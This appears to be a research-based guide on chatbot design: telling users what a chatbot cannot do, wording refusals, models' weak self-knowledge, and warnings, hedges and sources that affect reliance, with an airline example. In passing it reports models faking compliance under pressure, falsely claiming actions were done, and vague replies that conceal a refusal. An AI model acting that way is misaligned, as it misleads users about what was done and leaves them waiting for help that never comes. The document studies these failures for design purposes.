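In the study, some people who had tried to use an ability the assistant lacked concluded that it probably couldn't do the task, but others answered "I do not know". One of them had asked it to read a recipe aloud without success, and thought it might have misunderstood the request. This weakens the idea that visible failures correct users' beliefs. A failure shows only that one attempt didn't work, so users may need to be told plainly that the assistant can't do the task.

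The two kinds of explanation are therefore best used together. An advance explanation is most useful when the chatbot won't detect that it has reached a limit, and a later one can address the exact request that failed. No experiment discussed here shows that either kind makes users' beliefs more accurate, so this advice rests on reasoning.

### What to offer after a misunderstanding

In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked which responses to a breakdown people prefer. In one scripted conversation, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. The researchers wrote eight ways for the chatbot to continue.

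| Response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Best guess | Acts on its most likely interpretation without mentioning any doubt |
| Repeat | Admits that it didn't understand and asks again |
| Confirmation | Asks whether its interpretation is right |
| Options | Lists several possible requests and "none of the above" |
| Handover | Passes the customer to a person |
| Highlighted keywords | Marks the words that led to its interpretation |
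| Keyword confirmation | Shows those words and asks whether its interpretation is right |
| Unknown words | Marks the words it didn't recognise |

Participants watched two versions of a conversation and chose the chatbot they preferred. After excluding 137 people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,624 choices from 203 people. They ranked the responses with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength s and assumes that

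probability of preferring A to B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

If options had a strength of 3 and repeat had a strength of 1, for example, people would choose options 75% of the time.

Participants preferred options to each of the other seven. They liked having less to type, and some valued "none of the above" as a way out. Marking unknown words came second. The gap between these two is less certain than the paper suggests, because the researchers adjusted their significance threshold for 8 comparisons when they had made 28. Adjusting for all 28 makes the difference (p = 0.002) borderline.

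Handover to a person was the least preferred option when the customer's second attempt succeeded, but the second most preferred when that attempt failed, even though the person couldn't solve the problem immediately. The outcome of the second attempt isn't known at the first breakdown, and many of the Taiwanese bank's customers left after a single breakdown, so it makes sense to include handover among the options the first time.

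These are preferences between scripts that determined in advance whether the repair worked, whereas a real chatbot's options might all be wrong. The University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions* describes better evidence on effectiveness, from a field experiment by Gnewuch and Reinkemeier at a large insurance company. The experiment suggests that more breakdowns get resolved when the chatbot and customer work on them together.

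Marking unknown words is of little use now that language models recognise almost all of them. Offering options is still useful when a request is ambiguous. But the 2019 scenarios covered requests that the chatbot had misread, and requests it cannot fulfil need a different response. Asking a traveller to rephrase "refund me" implies that better wording might produce a refund. Open-ended answers in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns in customer service* (2023) also hint that the best repair depends on what the customer asks for.

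An apology can also explain the mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people mistakes by a language-model chatbot, each followed by two alternative apologies. People generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. They had no clear preference when the chatbot invented a citation, although they considered this mistake serious. Every apology came with a successful correction, so the study can't show whether an explanation makes up for the lack of a correction.

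### How people react to refusals

Refusing a request plainly is honest, but people dislike it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to requests that might be harmful or innocent, such as a request for classic jokes. Each participant received a motive to imagine, for example compiling a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with. The replies either answered in full or held back in one of four ways. These are the average ratings out of 7:

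| Reply | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Vague answer that never admits to holding back | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an alternative topic | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Bare refusal | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

The researchers recommend vague answers, which they call partial compliance. These may suit some safety refusals, but they would be a bad way to disclose a missing function. If a traveller asks for a refund, an airline's chatbot that can't issue refunds might reply that they depend on the fare type and can take several days. This sounds helpful, so the traveller may wait for money that nobody will send.

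A survey that asks users only to rate transparency could easily miss this problem. People rated the vague answer at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, although the researchers had designed the vague answer to conceal that it was a refusal. An operator who wants to know whether a reply discloses a limit should ask users what the limit is.

Among the open refusals, giving a reason raised the transparency score from 2.72 to 4.25 but the helpfulness score only from 1.70 to 2.30. The chatbot's alternatives were related topics, which don't get people what they asked for. A link to the refund form would, so it might well do better than the alternatives in this experiment.

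Refusals can also affect people differently when they have used an assistant for months. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people about language models and mental health, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. When one user remarked that alcohol now made him more tired than when he was young, the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he felt that it was no longer on his side.

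Another user, U1, described blunt refusals as shaming but still preferred them to gentle changes of subject. She found the changes of subject "camouflaged", which made it harder to work out what was happening. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had the opposite preference, but they judged each reply once and never had to find out where the limits were. Six interviews can't show how many regular users agree with U1, but they give a reason to distrust ratings of single replies.

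Users also wanted wording that attributed the limit to the system and did not suggest that they had misbehaved. U1 liked that Replika, a companion app, replied that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. That reply is kinder than an accusation, but it is misleading if the company has decided to block the topic, because it implies that the app will discuss the topic once it has learned more.

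### "Cannot" and "will not"

"I can't help with that" can mean that the chatbot lacks a function, that a rule forbids the request, or that something has temporarily broken. Each calls for a different next step.

| Why the request fails | Clear wording | What the traveller can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The function is missing | "This chat can't pay refunds." | Rewording won't help, but another channel might |
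| A rule forbids it | "This chat isn't allowed to change the name on a ticket. Staff can do it after checking your passport." | The change is possible, but needs someone with authority |
| Something has broken | "The booking system isn't responding." | The same request may work later |
| The request is unclear | "Which of your two flights do you want to move?" | More detail will help |

If a chatbot says it can't do something when a rule actually forbids it, users get a false idea of the technology. If it later does the same thing for someone else, or in response to different wording, they may conclude that they should keep asking whenever it says it can't do something. The opposite mistake, presenting a missing function as a refusal, encourages users to argue or justify themselves, which can't succeed.

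Refund requests add another ambiguity, because "I can't refund you" could mean that the chatbot can't issue refunds or that the traveller isn't entitled to one. A traveller who assumes the second may give up money the airline owes them. The reply has to make clear that the limit applies only to the chat.

Tang and colleagues mention earlier work that distinguishes technical refusals from social ones, but neither they nor Zheng and colleagues tested whether users can tell the two apart. The expected benefits of clearer wording are therefore inferred.

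Users may not believe a chatbot even when it correctly says it cannot do something. O'Brien and colleagues saw users insist that an assistant had an ability after it had denied having it. They suggest this may be rational, since these users know that models make things up. Insisting is also risky, because a model may abandon a true denial under pressure and fake compliance. An airline, for example, should test whether its chatbot still gives the same answer after a traveller objects twice.

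### Whether models know what they can do

Language models are not a reliable source of information about their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. On average, every model's estimates were higher than its actual success rate. For most models, though, the estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks the model could solve from those it couldn't.

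Experience of failure helped only some of the models. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned more. But after eight contracts, all the models still overestimated their chances of success, even though they could see the outcomes of the contracts they had accepted.

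The newest models in that study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, but more recent work does not show that the problem has gone away. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give way to pushback or misuse a tool. The correlation was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking it instead about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general, with a favourable bias. The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge.

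Other tests also find that models can, at best, partly predict their own behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that current models have measurable skill at predicting whether a change to a question would change their answer, but make simple mistakes. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request. When asked to write a question they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote one they could clearly answer.

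These studies are about performance and behaviour. Better self-knowledge wouldn't reveal whether an airline's chatbot can pay refunds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that functions such as web search belong to the deployment. Two companies can connect the same model to different tools, so the model can't learn from its training which company's chatbot it is running.

The developer has to supply that information. One way is to write in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation, that the chatbot can, for example, move flights and send boarding passes but has no access to payments. Developers also give the model descriptions of the tools it can use, but these may not mention missing functions. The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the list of functions on the screen should all come from the same record, or they will eventually contradict each other.

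A model may state a fact incorrectly even when it has been given the right information. If 4,000 travellers a month ask whether the chat can pay refunds, and the model wrongly answers yes 2% of the time, it makes 80 false promises a month. Even 100 tests without an error would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or 120 false promises a month. For important functions, it is safer to have ordinary software recognise the question and display a fixed answer. The software may sometimes fail to recognise the question, so the model still needs the right information.

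The same applies to reports of completed actions. A chatbot should wait for the booking system to confirm a flight change before telling the traveller that the flight has moved. Its message can then include the new flight time from that system so the traveller can check it.

### Answering "what can you do?"

The best answer depends on when the traveller asks. At the start of a conversation, they probably want an overview. The airline's chatbot could reply:

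> This chat can move your flight to another day, send you a new boarding pass and answer questions about travel rules. It can't pay refunds or book hotels. What do you need?

This repeats some of the greeting, but a traveller who asks has probably not read it. Like the list of functions, the reply includes things the chat can't do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that telling users which features a chatbot lacks may matter more than listing the ones it has. The reply ends with a question because many travellers have a particular task in mind, and helping with that task is more useful than listing more functions.

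After a failed request, the same words often mean "if you can't do that, what use are you?". A general list would not help with the problem the traveller still has. The chatbot should first explain how to get the original task done, then mention any related task it can do itself.

A chatbot should directly answer questions about specific abilities. If a traveller asks "can you change flights?", the chatbot should confirm that it can, give any important condition and ask for the booking number. Okada's conversations suggest that such questions often come just before a request, so answering only "yes" would add an unnecessary message. If the developer's record doesn't cover the ability, the chatbot should say that it doesn't know and offer to connect the traveller with staff, because guessing either way could create a new false belief.

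### One impossible request and two replies

Suppose a traveller can no longer fly on Tuesday and types "Refund my Tuesday flight". The fare may or may not qualify for a refund. A poor reply would be:

> I'm so sorry, I completely understand how frustrating this must be! Unfortunately, I can't process your request at this time. Could you try rephrasing it, or is there anything else I can help you with?

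The reply is polite and doesn't falsely state that the refund has been paid, so it is better than many of the replies in the WildChat logs. But "at this time" suggests that the traveller should come back later, and the invitation to rephrase suggests that the wording was at fault. The reply also apologises instead of explaining the problem, so the traveller can't tell whether the airline has turned down the refund.

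A better reply would be:

> This chat can't pay refunds, but you may still be able to get one. The refund form will check whether your fare qualifies. You'll need your booking number. If you would rather travel on another day, this chat can move your flight now.

The first sentence identifies the missing function and makes clear that it doesn't affect the traveller's right to a refund. The link to the form comes next because the traveller asked for a refund. The offer to move the flight comes last because a traveller who saw it first might suspect the airline of trying to avoid paying. If the form has been failing that day, the reply should direct travellers to staff instead, so that they don't run into a second failure.

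The airline can test the two replies by showing each to a different group and asking participants whether rewording the request could get the chat to pay the refund, whether the airline has decided that they aren't entitled to one, and what they would do next. In a live trial, it can count how many travellers repeat the request, how many complete the form, and how many phone about the refund within a week. Satisfaction ratings are also worth collecting, but some travellers will give any reply a low rating if they don't get their refund.

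## Using warnings and stated uncertainty to reduce reliance errors

A list of functions or a plain refusal helps with tasks a chatbot can't do, but not with wrong answers to questions it does handle. A traveller quoted a baggage fee that is €60 too low, for example, sees nothing wrong. Designers therefore add warnings, expressions of doubt, explanations and sources to prompt people to check. These can also lead people to reject right answers, so a fair test has to count those rejections as well as the wrong answers people accept.

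### Counting both kinds of error

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A traveller may distrust a chatbot and still accept its answer to save time, so trust ratings can't measure over-reliance.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The company tries it with and without a warning.

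| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Answers rejected | 8 | 30 |
| Final accuracy, if users who reject an answer are right half the time | 76 + 4 = 80% | 60 + 15 = 75% |

This warning would leave users with more wrong answers than before, even though a company that looked only at over-reliance would call it a success.

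The warning made users reject 22 more answers, 6 wrong and 16 right. If users had picked those 22 at random from the answers they used to accept, about 4 would have been wrong. So they became much more cautious and slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To make up for the 16 right answers they rejected, they would have to answer 16 of those 22 questions (73%) correctly by other means, which is easy for someone who can open the official fee table. If users always found the correct answer after rejecting the assistant's, final accuracy would be 84% without the warning and 90% with it.

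Final accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Accepting a wrong baggage fee might cost a traveller €60 at the airport, while rejecting a correct one might waste two minutes. If the first error is c times as bad as the second, the total harm is 16c + 4 without the warning and 10c + 20 with it. The warning reduces total harm if c is more than about 2.7.

We can check whether a warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just accept fewer answers, by subtracting the share of wrong answers they accept from the share of right answers they accept. In this example, the gap grows from 15 points (95 − 80) to 25 points (75 − 50). If both shares had fallen by 20 points, the gap would have stayed at 15, and the warning would only have made people more cautious. The gap is a rough guide, because it can't be large when people accept almost everything.

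### Standing notices

Many chatbots permanently display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Because the line is the same beside right and wrong answers, it doesn't show users which ones to doubt. It can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to think again or look something up.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a standing notice with two more elaborate measures. In their study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time.

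One group saw the advice alone. Another saw a sentence after every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The analysis covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, since nobody can tell whether someone relied on advice they already agreed with. These are the results for the logic questions:

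| | Accepted advice that was right | Accepted advice that was wrong | First share ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Notice | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the notice raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed less of the right advice with these two, but that drop could be due to chance.

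This is encouraging for a measure that is so easy to add, but the evidence is thin. The notice did not significantly improve final accuracy on the logic questions, and no measure significantly improved the ratio with the bean jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of ratios in all, so a single result just below the 5% threshold could easily be luck. The ratio can also improve while accuracy falls, as in the invented example above, where it rises from 1.19 to 1.5.

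The bean task shows how an intervention can make people more cautious about advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Hiding the final estimate cut reliance, counted as any movement towards the advice, from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for unhelpful advice. People had to finish the arithmetic themselves to find out what the advice was, and many apparently didn't bother.

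More detailed warnings can change people's attitudes, but it is unclear whether they change what people accept. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five health conversations with answers from GPT-5.2. A baseline group saw only the usual one-line notice. Four groups first read cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered general risks and others covered health, and two of these groups also read about how the models work.

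Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear effect. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI, who had also started with the most trust. They did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health questions (3.85, compared with 3.97 in the baseline group). The experiment didn't test whether people became better at spotting wrong answers. Every group saw a warning, so the results can't show whether the one-line notice has any effect.

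### Doubt about a particular answer

A warning attached only to doubtful answers could, in principle, show people which answers to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked, including the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions.

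One of these groups saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", in half the answers. Another saw an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", in half the answers. The third group saw no hedges. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw none (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI did best, getting 74.2% right, but the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

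An exploratory analysis shows which answers people accepted:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

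First-person hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since people accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12, so they mostly made people more cautious about all answers.

Random hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong, so any improvement must have come from what people did next. In the first-person group, people reported using the internet for 34% of answers with a hedge and 23% of those without. The hedge was a useful reminder to check, in a setting where checking was possible. But people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

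Why the first person worked better is less clear. About 21% of the people who saw "I'm not sure" thought the doubt reflected a limitation of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw "There is uncertainty". The second group was more likely to think that the evidence conflicted or the question was hard. If this difference explains the result, "This assistant isn't sure" might work as well, without the human-like "I" that can raise trust in other settings, but the experiment didn't include that wording.

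Small changes in wording can make a large difference to how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people chose to rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" might well change with another sample, but the overall range is wide enough to take seriously.

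#### The same doubt in other languages

A hedge that works in English may not work in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models, including GPT-4o, to answer exam questions in five languages and state how sure they were. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer, and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up.

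| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Emphatic answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated risk (the two multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o used more hedges in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that they take little notice of it. The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, since it combines exam questions with trivia and assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong emphatic answer as on a right one.

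Rathi and colleagues measured a risk but did not test a remedy, so their results can't show whether any wording helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The results do give an international airline reason to test its warnings separately in each language. The researchers also note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no stated level of confidence than on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge doesn't make an answer neutral.

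### Making the stated uncertainty accurate

Randomly placed warnings worked in the medical experiment because people could look things up, but accurate warnings should work much better. Suppose the airline's chatbot answers 100 questions about baggage fees and gets 30 wrong. The airline can flag 20 answers, and travellers check those in the fee table and accept the rest. If 15 of the flagged answers are wrong, travellers end up with 85 correct fees. If the airline flags answers at random, about 6 of the flagged answers will be wrong and travellers will end up with about 76 correct fees. Travellers check 20 answers in both cases, so a survey about how careful they were would not show the difference.

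Language models have some usable information about which of their answers are wrong, but their ordinary replies don't convey it well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using experiments with 301 people. They calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. For short answers, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the written answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

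The researchers measured two things. Calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy:

calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|).

Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 60 answers and gets 75% of them right, and is 50% sure of each of 40 others and gets 50% of those right. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. The second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

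A user's confidence can be well calibrated without helping them identify wrong answers. If an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, a user who is 80% sure of every answer has no calibration error but cannot tell which 20 answers are wrong.

| Source of answers | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
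| GPT-4o (short answers) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People reading the models' normal explanations were only slightly better than guessing. Longer explanations made them more confident, but no better at discriminating.

In further experiments, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To estimate the effect of wording that always matched the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where it did. Both calibration and discrimination improved. This is the best evidence here that stated uncertainty can improve discrimination rather than only making users more cautious. But the researchers selected the ratings afterwards, so nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

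Accurate wording improved people's judgement but not their answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people could choose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to do better. Similarly, an accurate warning about a baggage fee doesn't help a traveller who has no fee table to consult.

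Test results are a better basis for the warnings on a company's chatbot than the chatbot's own judgment of when to say "I'm not sure." Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimated their chances of success at programming tasks, and a model's written doubts may not match the probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. If tests show that an airline's chatbot gets 30% of baggage fees wrong but almost no flight times, the airline can attach a warning to every answer about fees.

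#### Words or numbers

In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues expressed uncertainty in words, although numbers are more precise, because earlier research had found that people often misread numerical uncertainty and find verbal expressions more natural. They also cite a study in which displaying an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, so it isn't settled whether words or numbers work better.

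The accuracy gauge shown before use has one weakness that a figure beside each answer avoids, which is that it averages over many answers. But users may not know where the figure comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with medical questions, several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had determined its certainty, and so found it hard to act on. Users can see where the figure comes from in "In our tests, about 3 in 10 baggage fees were wrong", but not in "Confidence: 70%".

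Highlighting doubtful words has a similar problem. Bo and colleagues marked words to which the model gave a low probability. A word can have a low probability just because the model could have used a synonym, such as "so" instead of "therefore", while a false fact can have a high probability and go unmarked. Their participants found the highlighted advice less accurate and less helpful than unmarked advice.

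### Explanations and sources

Showing people the reasoning or evidence behind an answer might help them judge it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 people. They chose yes-or-no factual questions that most people got wrong on their own, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Half of the answers were wrong.

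| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of the accuracy on questions Theta got right and on those it got wrong.)

Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the questions had surprising answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but did little to help them tell the two apart. Sources did help, increasing acceptance of right answers by 6 points and reducing acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

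Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never opened a link. Some took the presence of links as evidence that the answer was right, as Copilot's users did in the study by Seymour and colleagues. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information. Invented links, or links that don't support the chatbot's answer, could have the opposite effect.

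Sometimes an explanation contradicted itself. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil has only about half the continent's people. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Some people evidently read the explanations and notice contradictions. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers didn't put them there deliberately, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject right answers with contradictory explanations.

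Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users, but if a company's software can detect a contradiction, it should probably block the chatbot's answer. Sources are more useful to the airline than highlighted contradictions. The chatbot could link to the relevant row of the fee table and show the official fee beside its answer, so that travellers could check it without opening anything. This should help the many people who never click, although the experiment didn't test it.

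Making answers easy to check may matter as much as warning users about them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, many participants checked answers even when they saw no uncertainty information. The researchers think this may be because the questions were medical, participants already knew that AI makes things up, and the interface prominently displayed links and a search tool.

### Displaying what happens inside the model

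Researchers have also tried showing users measurements of a model's internal activity. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) extended the static preview of a chatbot's personality from *Neural Transparency*. They measured how strongly activity inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, matched patterns associated with six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. A chart beside the chat showed the results and updated after every message.

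Some of the experiment's 246 participants saw the changing chart, some saw a fixed chart calculated before the conversation, and some saw only a list of traits. After chatting for ten minutes, they rated the chatbot on each trait. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the internal measurements than people without one (by 0.36 standard deviations), and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one (by 0.32). People without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour, although they were no better at it.

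The participants got better at judging the chatbot's personality, but they didn't judge whether its answers were right. A chart showing high sycophancy could warn a user that the chatbot may be agreeing with their mistake, but the researchers didn't test whether the chart led people to reject more wrong answers.

The internal measurements may also be the wrong standard. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies and rated the chatbot as very kind and empathetic. The study counts this as a large error because the internal score for empathy was negative throughout. For someone who wanted kind replies, the participant's judgement may have been more useful than the score. An airline would gain little from such a chart, since a traveller asking about baggage needs to know whether the quoted fee is correct.

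### Repeated warnings and better models

People may stop noticing a warning that they see every day. Bo and colleagues raise the possibility of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. But their participants answered only four questions each, and those in the medical experiment answered eight, so neither study can show how people respond after a hundred warnings.

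Users may have good reason to ignore a warning that is always displayed. Someone who checks every answer finds one error in every 5 checks if the assistant is right 80% of the time, but only one in 50 if it is right 98% of the time. Most people will stop checking well before the 50th answer, even though the next error may be serious.

General warnings also do more harm as models improve if people can't check the answers. Suppose the assistant in the first example were right on 98 of 100 questions, and users responded to the warning exactly as before. Without the warning, they would accept 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. With it, they would accept 75% and 50%. If they were right half the time after rejecting an answer, the warning would lower their final accuracy from about 96% to 86%, a loss of nearly 10 points, compared with 5 in the first example.

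The experiments described here that counted accepted answers and named their models used GPT-4o or older models, and the researchers often arranged for half the answers to be wrong. The 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues used a much newer model but measured only attitudes. The older results are still useful for showing how people react to a warning, but they are a poor guide to whether a warning would improve accuracy with a current assistant, because that depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong.

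Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only where errors are common, or varying them and working them into the conversation. They think a fixed notice may suit new and occasional users. Most of an airline's customers fit that description, but its staff may use the same assistant fifty times a day.

The airline can measure habituation by recording how often staff check a flagged answer after their first, tenth and hundredth warning. It should compare them with colleagues who see no warnings, because people also check less as they learn that an assistant is usually right. A successful one-day trial is misleading if over-reliance returns to its original level within a month.

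### Agents that act for the user

Ibrahim and colleagues use a definition of over-reliance that includes both accepting a wrong output and inappropriately delegating a decision to an AI. Inappropriate delegation matters more with agents, which might search for a flight, choose one and pay for it. The money may be gone by the time the user sees the result, so a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath the receipt comes too late.

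Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which adding friction, or delegating only some steps of a longer task, changed how much people relied on an agent. Karny and colleagues suggest that displaying internal activity could reveal when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, but they tested the display only in conversation. Any conclusion here about how well a warning about an answer carries over to approving an action is therefore an inference.

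The same arithmetic applies when users approve actions instead of accepting answers. Refusing a correct booking usually wastes a minute, while approving a booking for the wrong day could cost several hundred euros. This puts c far above 2.7, so a warning may be worthwhile even if it makes people reject many correct actions. But if an agent asks for approval at each of 15 steps, people will quickly learn to press "yes" without reading.

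It makes more sense to ask only before actions that cost money or are hard to undo, and to show details the user can check. "Pay €240 for the 7:10 flight to Rome on Tuesday 9 March?" is better than "I'm fairly sure this is the right flight. Continue?". As with reports of completed actions, these details should come from the booking system, not the agent.

The airline can test such a request before launch by asking volunteers to book a trip and planting errors in some of the agent's proposals, such as the wrong Tuesday or an extra passenger. It should count how many faulty bookings the volunteers approve and how many correct ones they refuse. Some volunteers should make enough bookings for the request to become routine.
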